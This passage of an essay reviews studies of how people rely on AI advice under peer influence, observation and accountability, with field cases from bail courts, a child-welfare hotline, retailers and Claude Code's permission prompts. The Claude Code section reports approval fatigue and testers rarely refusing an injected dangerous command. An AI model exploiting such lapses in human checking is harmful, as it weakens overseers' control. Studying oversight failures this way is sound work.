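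In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinions came from another AI model, although they came from the same human peers. The label made no significant difference to reliance. People seem to have responded to the disagreement itself, whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. This favours inference over conformity as the explanation, at least among strangers. The peers were anonymous workers whom participants would never meet, so participants had little reason to please them. Disagreeing with a colleague could feel very different.

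Participants were not very good at judging how reliable their peers were. The peers who agreed with the AI least often did so on only 30% of the reviews. Because the AI was right on 75%, those peers can't have been right on more than about 55%, barely better than chance. They still reduced participants' reliance on the AI more than the other peers did. Without feedback, participants could not easily find out how inaccurate these peers were.

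The median participant also took only 176 seconds to finish the first experiment, which had 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. Nobody can read that much in under three minutes, so most participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied heavily on the advice on the screen. A programmer who has worked through a change in detail would probably be harder to sway, but one approving a long queue of changes might behave much like these workers.

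In a third experiment, 336 participants first saw only the AI's answer, and some could then request a peer's opinion. Across everyone with that option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. But when peers usually agreed with the AI, participants who requested at least one opinion accepted fewer wrong answers than comparable participants without the option, and they didn't reject more right ones. This result is encouraging for teams that ask for a second reviewer only on doubtful changes, though people who seek advice may differ from those who don't in ways the comparison missed.

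### A crowd against an algorithm

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compared advice from peers with advice from an algorithm. In three experiments, 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph, then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers described the second estimate either as the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advice was the same in both cases.

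The researchers scored how far people moved towards the advice on the same 0-to-1 scale that Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists. In the first experiment, advice labelled as coming from an algorithm scored 0.11 higher on average. The gap between the labels was almost 0.04 wider on harder photographs, and it widened by nearly the same amount in the other two experiments. Difficulty had a larger effect than the label, raising the score by 0.15 in the first experiment whichever label people saw.

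These results make sense if participants considered which adviser was likely to be better. They may have expected a trained algorithm to be good at counting a dense crowd and had less confidence in a large number of casual guessers (although the average of such guesses is often accurate). If so, the guessers lost influence where participants most needed help. The shift was small, though, and participants still moved their estimates considerably towards the guessers'.

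In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice, and the reduction was a little larger for the algorithm (over 14 percentage points) than for the crowd (11). That difference is a mild form of algorithm aversion after a visible error. The lower weight on bad advice also shows that participants could partly judge the advice by looking at the photograph again, without a published error rate or any feedback.

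A programmer reviewing a change too complicated to follow might likewise give more weight to the agent's explanation than to a colleague's hunch. But in many teams, the colleague would advise trusting the agent. The crowd in these experiments gave a competing estimate and never endorsed the algorithm, so the results don't show what happens when a difficult task, confident-sounding output and a team's approval all encourage a reviewer to rely on the machine.

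## Experiments in which an evaluator sees the reliance

Participants in those experiments learned what other people did, but nobody judged them for their own choices. At work, a manager can often see how much someone relies on AI, because the software can record every suggestion they accept or refuse. David Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, ran two experiments to test whether being observed in this way changes how much people rely on AI. In both, people relied on the AI less and got more answers wrong when they expected someone to see how much they relied on it.

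### A job with a better-paid repeat at stake

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, a worker first chose a category and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true, and that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people.

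He also told them that 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20, and that an HR specialist's scores would guide the choice. The specialist was real and scored anonymous profiles. In the private condition, the profile showed only the percentage of final answers that were right. In the public condition, it also showed how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what their profile would show, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

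Those instructions gave workers no obvious reason to use the AI less. They did so anyway.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, only images where the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in switching was 4.3 percentage points, or about two fewer switches per worker over 50 images, with slightly more than one extra wrong answer. It is statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 7 points based on the standard error. It was stable from the first images to the last and similar for men and women, for different ethnic groups, and for novices and veterans of the platform.

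The AI was equally accurate in both conditions, and workers had the same information about its accuracy. So the difference can't be explained by its error rate, or by any obvious difference in what workers believed about it. In terms of the earlier equation, the experiment holds the error rate E at 15% and lowers the social pressure N, because the pressure here is against relying. This is strong evidence against the idea that reliance depends only on how often the machine is wrong. But the effect was modest. Even when workers knew the specialist would see their reliance, they switched to the AI's answer in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with them.

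### Fewer switches, but no better judgement

Almog found no sign that people examined the AI's answers more carefully when their reliance was visible. Workers in the public condition spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the evidence for that difference is weak and those answers were not significantly better. These workers spent no longer deciding whether to switch.

Workers in the public condition also didn't get better at choosing when to switch. When they followed the AI, they were right as often as workers in the private condition. As another check, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private workers' data, which lowered their reliance to the public level. This reduced the private workers' average gain from the AI's help from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, close to the public workers' actual gain of 20.3. The public workers therefore did about as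 well as if they had refused extra recommendations at random.

The workers must therefore have rejected right and wrong recommendations in roughly equal proportions. Visibility probably also reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted, but the AI was right on 85% of images, so there were few wrong answers to avoid. If the AI had been wrong more often than the workers, the same reluctance would have raised their accuracy.

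For a programmer, the equivalent would be a dashboard that shows managers how often each reviewer approves an agent's changes without asking for edits. A reviewer with a 98% approval rate might start requesting small, pointless edits to avoid looking careless. Those requests would lower the approval rate without catching the double discount.

### Reassurance about the workers' records

The figures for the public condition combine two groups of about 150 workers each. Almog told one group that he had assured the specialist of all candidates' solid record on Upwork. He expected this to make them worry less about being seen to use AI, because the specialist would have less reason to draw conclusions about them from it. But switching fell by 4.6 percentage points in that group and by 4.0 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in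 both groups.

Workers spent longer on the screen with the extra message, so they probably read it. Several said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they used less AI to try to meet them. Almog compares the message to the knowledge an evaluator gains by dealing with the same person repeatedly. The comparison seems generous, because the specialist learns little about any one candidate from a sentence about the whole group. A manager who has worked with a programmer for three years knows much more, and the programmer may worry less as a result.

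Besides making reliance visible, the public condition may also have led workers to think that the employer regards changing answers as a bad sign. A worker who learns that the evaluator will see "how often each worker changed their answer" could infer this because there would otherwise be little point in reporting it. The worker would still be responding to career incentives, but the response would depend on how the employer presents the figure.

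### What workers feared to signal

Almog then tried to find out what workers thought their use of AI would reveal about them. Employers on Upwork leave feedback that future employers can read. After the task, each worker chose one of three statements for Almog's firm to include in its feedback: that they put in strong effort, that they were highly skilled, or that they had confidence in their own judgement. Because the choice affected the worker's profile, it was better evidence than an ordinary survey answer.

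Workers in the public conditions also learned that the feedback would say whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

| Statement chosen | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| High skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. Almog concludes that workers feared heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of themselves. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated how important it was to signal each trait. Confidence in judgement came last for work in general and first for work with AI.

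However, the instructions may have produced part of this shift. Workers in the public conditions read that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, and that the statement they chose could help address this concern. Confidence in one's own judgement is the most natural reply to that worry. Effort also remained the most popular choice by a wide margin, so for many workers the wish to look hard-working mattered more than the fear of seeming unsure.

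The feedback never actually mentioned anyone's use of AI. Northwestern's ethics committee was concerned that mentioning this could harm workers, so Almog asked the workers whether they objected and promised to leave it out for everyone if anyone did. About 30% asked him to remove it.

### Workers as evaluators

Almog offered the repeat job to 140 workers, and 135 accepted. Before starting, those from the public conditions took the specialist's role and scored 20 profiles of other returning workers, each showing accuracy and reliance on the AI in the first job. The higher they ranked someone, the more likely they were to be paired with that person. They earned 25 cents for each answer their partner got right in the second job, so they had a financial reason to care only about how accurate the partner would be.

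On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. By these figures, someone with 70% accuracy who switched on 10% of images would score about 4 points higher than someone with 80% accuracy who switched on 50%.

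Almog analyzed each of the 93 evaluators separately and found a statistically significant effect of reliance for 70, of whom 69 penalized it. He suggests that workers expected the specialist to penalize AI use because they would have done so themselves.

The penalty may be rational. A score on 50 images is a noisy measure of ability, and someone who reached 80% with little help is probably better at judging images alone than someone who reached it by switching often. It is less clear that they would be a better partner with the same AI to help them. Almog's regressions show how evaluators scored the profiles, but not whether heavy users of the AI did worse in the second job.

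The evaluators may also have learned from Almog's experiment to penalize reliance. All of them had done the first job knowing that someone would see their reliance, and had then read the reminder that heavy use might worry employers.

### How a penalty changes the choice to switch

Almog's model of the worker's decision shows how such a penalty reduces accuracy. Let h be the worker's confidence in their first answer, A the chance that the AI is right, and λ the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. Switching raises the chance of a correct answer by A − h and costs λ, so a worker who wants the highest score should switch when

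A − h > λ, or equivalently h < A − λ

If the evaluator ignores reliance, λ is zero, and with A at 0.85 the worker should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure. If the worker expects the average penalty that the 93 evaluators applied, λ is 0.36 and the threshold drops to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure they saw a bear would then keep that answer, even though the AI's answer has an 85% chance of being right.

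If the evaluator rewards reliance, λ is negative. With a reward worth a tenth of a correct answer, the worker should switch whenever they are less than 95% sure, which means giving up some answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's. In the model, a penalty and a reward both reduce accuracy, because each moves the worker away from the threshold that gives the most correct answers.

That prediction assumes people start at the best threshold, and the private workers evidently did not. They would have got 85% of images right by following the AI every time, but they got 79.1%. A small reward for using this AI might therefore have made them more accurate. A large reward, or the same small reward with a less accurate AI, could have made them less accurate.

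### A video call with no money at stake

Workers may dislike being seen to rely on AI even when they can't lose a job over it. Almog (2025) tested this in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* by giving the same task to 220 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They received $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that Almog, who hosted the calls, would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

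People who expected a review switched their answers on 39.5% of images and were 78.2% accurate, compared with 44.0% and 80.9% for the others. They lowered their own chance of a bonus to avoid a minute of slight awkwardness with a stranger. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people expecting a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group.

Switching fell by about as much as it did on Upwork, where a repeat contract was at stake. This raises some doubt about whether career prospects were the main cause there. Embarrassment seems a less likely cause on Upwork, though, because the profiles were anonymous and workers never met the specialist. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since the two groups differed and the estimate from the video-call experiment is imprecise (plausibly from about 0.4 to 8.6 points).

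In the video-call experiment, the whole effect seemed to come from participants who weren't white, and Almog warned that visibility might worsen inequality at work. But the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups. The earlier result came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so it was probably due to chance or something specific to the video call.

### Whether colleagues think less of people who use AI

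Other experiments suggest that Almog's workers had some reason to worry. Reif and colleagues found that people expect others to think poorly of them if they use AI at work, and that others do. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of their experiments, in which 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

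In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who often used it tended to prefer daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, such as sending personalized emails, and people rated AI users as slightly better suited to the job.

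So whether a worker has reason to fear an evaluator depends on who is evaluating and what the job involves. Reif pointed out that the evaluators knew nothing else about the people they judged, so an employee with a long reputation for hard work may have less to lose.

Programmers can face the penalty too. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and said that another engineer had written it, either with or without AI. Engineers who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences by gender or age, so it isn't clear who is penalized most.

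These ratings concern the use of AI to produce work, which is closer to adoption than to reliance on a particular output. An engineer who thinks less of a colleague for generating code with AI might think more of one who carefully reviews AI-generated code.

*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* shows that how clinicians use AI can matter. In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine to rate a fictional physician treating a patient with diabetes.

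| How the physician used generative AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the primary tool for the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Using AI only to verify a decision lowered the physician's rated skill less than half as much as relying on it to make the decision. The same clinicians rated generative AI as moderately useful for accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if their institution had customized it (4.96). Many of them apparently thought that AI helps and also that a skilled physician shouldn't need it.

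This was a convenience sample from one health system. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and another 123 people started the survey without finishing it. Patients may have similar reservations, though. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictional family doctors as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book appointments with them, if the doctors' advertisements mentioned using AI.

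A physician who worries about such opinions could think a case through before consulting the AI, which might prevent some over-reliance. But the physician could also ignore good advice, or follow it without telling anyone. Unlike Almog's workers, people in a hospital or a software company can often hide their reliance.

### Accountability for accuracy

An evaluator who sees only the results might have a very different effect from one who sees how often a person agrees with the machine. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the first kind of accountability and found that students working with an automated aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

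This kind of accountability gives people a reason to follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Almog's private condition is similar because the specialist saw only accuracy. His public condition added a second figure, which workers could improve simply by refusing help. In the checking rule, reviewers who are accountable for errors lose more when one gets through (a higher L), so they should check more. Holding them accountable for agreeing too often rewards them for disagreeing, even if they haven't checked.

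Accountability for results doesn't always work, either. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of them that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. Professional pilots might also already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

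One small experiment varied both accountability and a decision aid's error rate. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

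If this is right, a social factor changed how much a machine's errors affected the final result, which neither explanation predicts alone. Perhaps accountable students checked the poor aid's advice more closely. But the experiment counted identification errors, not how often students followed or checked the aid. The 52 students were also divided among four combinations, with only about 13 in each, so the pattern needs confirmation in a larger study.

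### A second person on the crew

Many software teams require a second reviewer, partly because they hope people take more care when someone else is present. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, tested whether this happens with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They kept a simulated aircraft on course, watched its gauges and reported its position. An automated aid told them when to act, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

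On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help, nor did telling students they must verify.

Only one kind of training reduced errors. Students taught about the tendency to over-rely on automated aids, and about the two kinds of error it causes, followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify the instructions. The training didn't help students notice events that the aid had missed.

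Both students in this experiment were responsible for monitoring the display, and neither had any power over the other's prospects, so the partner was not an evaluator. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, much as a second reviewer at a company has their own work. The result therefore doesn't contradict the studies of accountability, but it suggests that adding a second person to check isn't enough to create accountability.

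In another of Skitka's experiments, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. These are correlations among 39 people, but they suggest that how responsible people feel and what they believe about the aid's errors can both matter in the same task.

### An evaluator who wants to see AI use

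All of Almog's workers faced an evaluator who might think less of them for relying on AI. Some employers now reward AI use, as Meta does in its performance reviews, and workers there could rely on AI more when an evaluator can see it. None of these experiments gave workers an evaluator known to favour heavy use and measured how often they accepted the AI's answers.

The nearest evidence is about what evaluators think of people who use AI. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, people who disclose that they use AI usually seem lazier to others, but this effect almost disappears at companies that celebrate AI use. People who disclose AI use there even seem more efficient than those who don't. Atlassian sells software to such companies, and staff at these companies may differ from other workers in ways unrelated to company culture. The finding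 fits Reif and colleagues' result that managers who often use AI tend to prefer candidates who also do.

If evaluators' opinions can reverse, workers' behaviour might too, but not necessarily by the same amount. A programmer whose manager likes AI could look enthusiastic by running the agent all day while still reading every line it writes. The specialist on Upwork saw how often workers accepted the AI's answers, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

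A direct test would need few changes to Almog's design. The evaluator's instructions could favour workers who make the most of the AI, and the AI could be right on 85% of images for some workers and 50% for others. If workers switched more often to the AI's answers in both cases, despite being told how accurate it was, the employer's preference would be causing over-reliance. If they switched more often only with the better AI, they would still be responding to its error rate.

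## Records of how checkers behave on the job

Courts, shops and software companies keep records of how people responded to real recommendations on the job, where they had work to finish, colleagues around them and careers to consider. But researchers couldn't control what else changed in those workplaces, and the records, including those from GitHub, rarely show whether anyone checked the machine's output.

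### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

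Users presumably have the same colleagues and manager whether they see a plan or a prompt, so a general norm of trusting the agent doesn't easily explain the gap. Plans are rarer and easier to judge than the prompts, which can run to hundreds a day. The 39% isn't an error rate either, because a user may reject a sound plan after deciding they want something else.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Users may have been learning that they could trust the agent, or they may have been copying their colleagues' settings. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

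Usage also changes with experience. New users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give the agent more freedom, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work the agent does between a user's messages.)

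This could mean that experienced users supervise the whole task more closely instead of approving every step. But users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Turns may also get longer with experience. If an experienced user's turns contained three times as many actions, interrupting 9% of them would mean fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did before. People who got poor results early on may also have stopped using the agent before they became experienced. Anthropic thinks part of the shift may come from users changing a cautious default to suit their preferences.

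None of these figures shows whether the approvals were right. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic reported this to promote an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they might have been more careful at work. The people who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, no colleague or manager gave these testers a reason to care less as the session went on, so repetition explains the fall more naturally than norms do.

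In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default on its individual and team plans. People on those plans now see far fewer prompts, so later approval rates won't be comparable with the 97%.

### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of a machine's outputs that people reject or change. For Claude Code's permission prompts it was 3%, but that low rate doesn't by itself show that people were rubber-stamping. If 30 in every 1,000 commands deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 3% override rate as one who refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, 0.9 of the bad ones. If only 2 commands in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2% of the time, and 3% would be far too high.

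Reviewers may also have a low override rate because checking isn't worth the effort. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose checking threshold is 8.3%, would sensibly check nothing from an agent they believed was wrong 3% of the time, so their override rate would be zero.

A low override rate may also mean that the organization punishes disagreement. A clerk who has to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor to sign it may notice an error and let it pass. Anyone judging by the override rate would then wrongly conclude that the clerk hadn't checked the output.

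A high rejection rate proves just as little, since people can reject good outputs as carelessly as they accept bad ones. Neither a high nor a low rate means much unless someone knows which outputs were wrong. Workplaces rarely have this information, but a software fault in Pennsylvania happened to provide it.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County's hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some displayed scores too high or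 too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports. When the tool marked a case as mandatory to investigate, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but this fell to 57% when a fault had caused the marking. They were therefore more likely to override the tool when it was wrong, even though every override needed approval.

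Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported their judgment, as the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with an understated score, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

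The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, because workers investigated about 45% of all cases, and some of the cases marked by mistake surely deserved a visit for other reasons. Most of the scoring errors were also small. Even the corrected score only predicts harm, so a worker who departs from it may know something it leaves out. In a later version of the study, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in the workers' decisions than in the algorithm's scores alone.

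Before the tool arrived, the workers investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, so they did not ignore it. The overall investigation rate hardly changed, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. Workload therefore limited how many high-scoring cases the workers could investigate, whatever they thought of the tool.

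The workers may never have suspected a fault. Someone who listens to the call and reads the family's file before looking at the score will depart from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, even without knowing that any are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still see the original records, which were correct, and that they had learned the job before there was a score. In the checking rule, both would raise q, the chance that a check catches an error. A programmer who works out what a discount code should do before opening the agent's version has a similar advantage.

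So workers here relied less on the tool in the individual cases where its score was wrong, though nobody had told them its error rate. The study has no measure of what colleagues did, and the effect of supervisors' expectations can't be separated out because the approval rule arrived together with the tool. Except at the very top of the scale, workers corrected overstated scores much less than understated ones. Blame may explain this, since a worker who fears missing a case of abuse has little reason to resist a score that is too high.

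### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city often override their algorithm's recommendations, mostly for the worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Before each hearing, the judge saw a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could ignore the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain and 18% overall.

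It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. A strict judge will also see less misconduct just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct among the people the judge released − misconduct if the algorithm had released the same number

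If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared them with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Some people in the second group were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody below a given score. The misconduct in those judges' cases gives a good idea of how everyone below that score would behave if released.

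On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In this court, most judges relied on the algorithm too little, or at least in the wrong cases.

The best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court administrator could not have used override rates to tell who was exercising good judgement. The weaker judges gave more weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and were more likely to release people despite real warning signs noted in the report.

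Other goals don't seem to explain the result. State law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the findings barely changed when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Workload may play a part, since hearings usually last under five minutes and judges generally decide beforehand from the report, but that was true of the good judges too. The researchers suggest regularly telling judges what released defendants went on to do, to help them learn when their hunches fail. The data don't cover what judges think their colleagues do.

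### Recommendations and blame

In June 2011, Kentucky began advising bail judges on how to use defendants' risk scores, without changing how the scores were calculated. Judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk level. The new policy recommended against money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, whenever that level was low or moderate.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses high-risk cases as a comparison and finds that lenient decisions rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases after the change. Part of that rise came from the policy's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation itself raised leniency by 30–40% in cases near the line between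 moderate and high risk.

The predictions were no more accurate than before, so a better error rate can't be the cause. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. This lowers L in the checking rule, so the judge can rely on the recommendation more.

The result could be explained in other ways. Judges also learned from the recommendation what the state's policymakers approved of, which is close to an injunctive norm. Some judges may also have changed their beliefs about the risk itself, if they took the recommendation to mean that "moderate" risk was lower than they had thought. That seems unlikely for defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, since they were obviously low-risk already, and leniency rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

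In 2002, Virginia began recommending alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low risk scores, but judges followed the recommendation less than half the time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were still 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

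Many departures had little to do with doubts about accuracy. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges were systematically lenient with young defendants because they considered them less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac concluded in the 2024 published version of their study that such departures suggest judges had other objectives. A judge may accept the prediction and still think prison is wrong for a 19-year-old, so such an override isn't under-reliance.

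Virginia also shows how an official compliance figure can mislead. Its sentencing commission monitors whether judges keep to the state's guidelines, and the rate has stayed around 80% since 2000. But the risk tool only added the option of an alternative to jail for low-risk offenders, so a judge who gave one of them the usual jail term still counted as fully compliant. Judges could therefore ignore most of the tool's advice without lowering the compliance rate.

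In 2009, compliance became a formal part of judges' reappointment evaluations, which happen every eight years. If career expectations strongly drove compliance, it should have risen, but it stayed at roughly 80%. This is weak evidence, because judges already knew that the commission was watching and a statewide average can hide changes in individual courts.

Blame may have mattered more in the sentencing of sex offenders. Virginia designed their risk score so that it could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell after it was introduced. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency they already favoured. This is one of several possible explanations, but Albright proposes the same mechanism for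 Kentucky.

### Hiring managers and shop stock

Hiring managers also seem to overrule tests too often. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into top, middle and bottom groups, and managers were encouraged to use the results but could still hire whom they liked. Testing increased new employees' average stay by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

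The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone from the middle group while someone from the top group was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions made worse hires. If they had mainly been using information the test didn't capture, their hires should have been better. But these managers' main duty was to fill vacancies. A manager who needs someone by Monday may take the applicant who can start then, which would look like bad judgement when hires are measured by how long they stay.

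The clearest field evidence about peers comes from Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they got advice from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model they couldn't easily understand, which used 16 weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays.

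*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff accepted more advice from an algorithm they couldn't understand than from a simple one they could. When the simple algorithm recommended something odd, staff would make up a story about why it had gone wrong and then overrule it. This was often a mistake. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

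Staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. The researchers interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these stocking decisions, and found that this knowledge reassured people who were unsure what to do. But the researchers didn't vary the colleagues' involvement separately, so acceptance could have risen because of that involvement, because the complex model was harder to dispute, or because it used more data. Colleagues who have tested a model also know something about how well it works, so trusting it for that reason is closer to inference than to conformity. Their testing is stronger evidence of quality than the mere fact that five colleagues use a coding agent.

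IESE Business School describes a study of seven sales campaigns at Zara, another fashion retailer, in which most managers were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check. Claude Code's users, by contrast, seem to respond to large numbers of prompts by approving them. Perhaps overloaded people do whatever takes least effort, which is clicking "approve" in Claude Code and pricing by habit at Zara. If so, heavy workloads will cause over-reliance or under-reliance depending on how the employer has set up the task.

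### After a bad outcome and before an election

People can change how much they rely on AI because they learn about its errors or because someone starts watching them, and records of their behavior should differ between the two cases. Checkers who have learned where a machine fails should override it more on that kind of output, get more answers right, and keep doing so until the machine improves. Checkers who are being watched should lean towards whichever choice the observer is least likely to punish, whether or not it is correct, and stop when the scrutiny ends.

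Zara offers an example of learning. When the company gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue their prices had earned, the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. They had apparently been unaware of how much their overrides cost. (The company may also have been signalling that it cared about revenue, so some effect of scrutiny is possible even here.)

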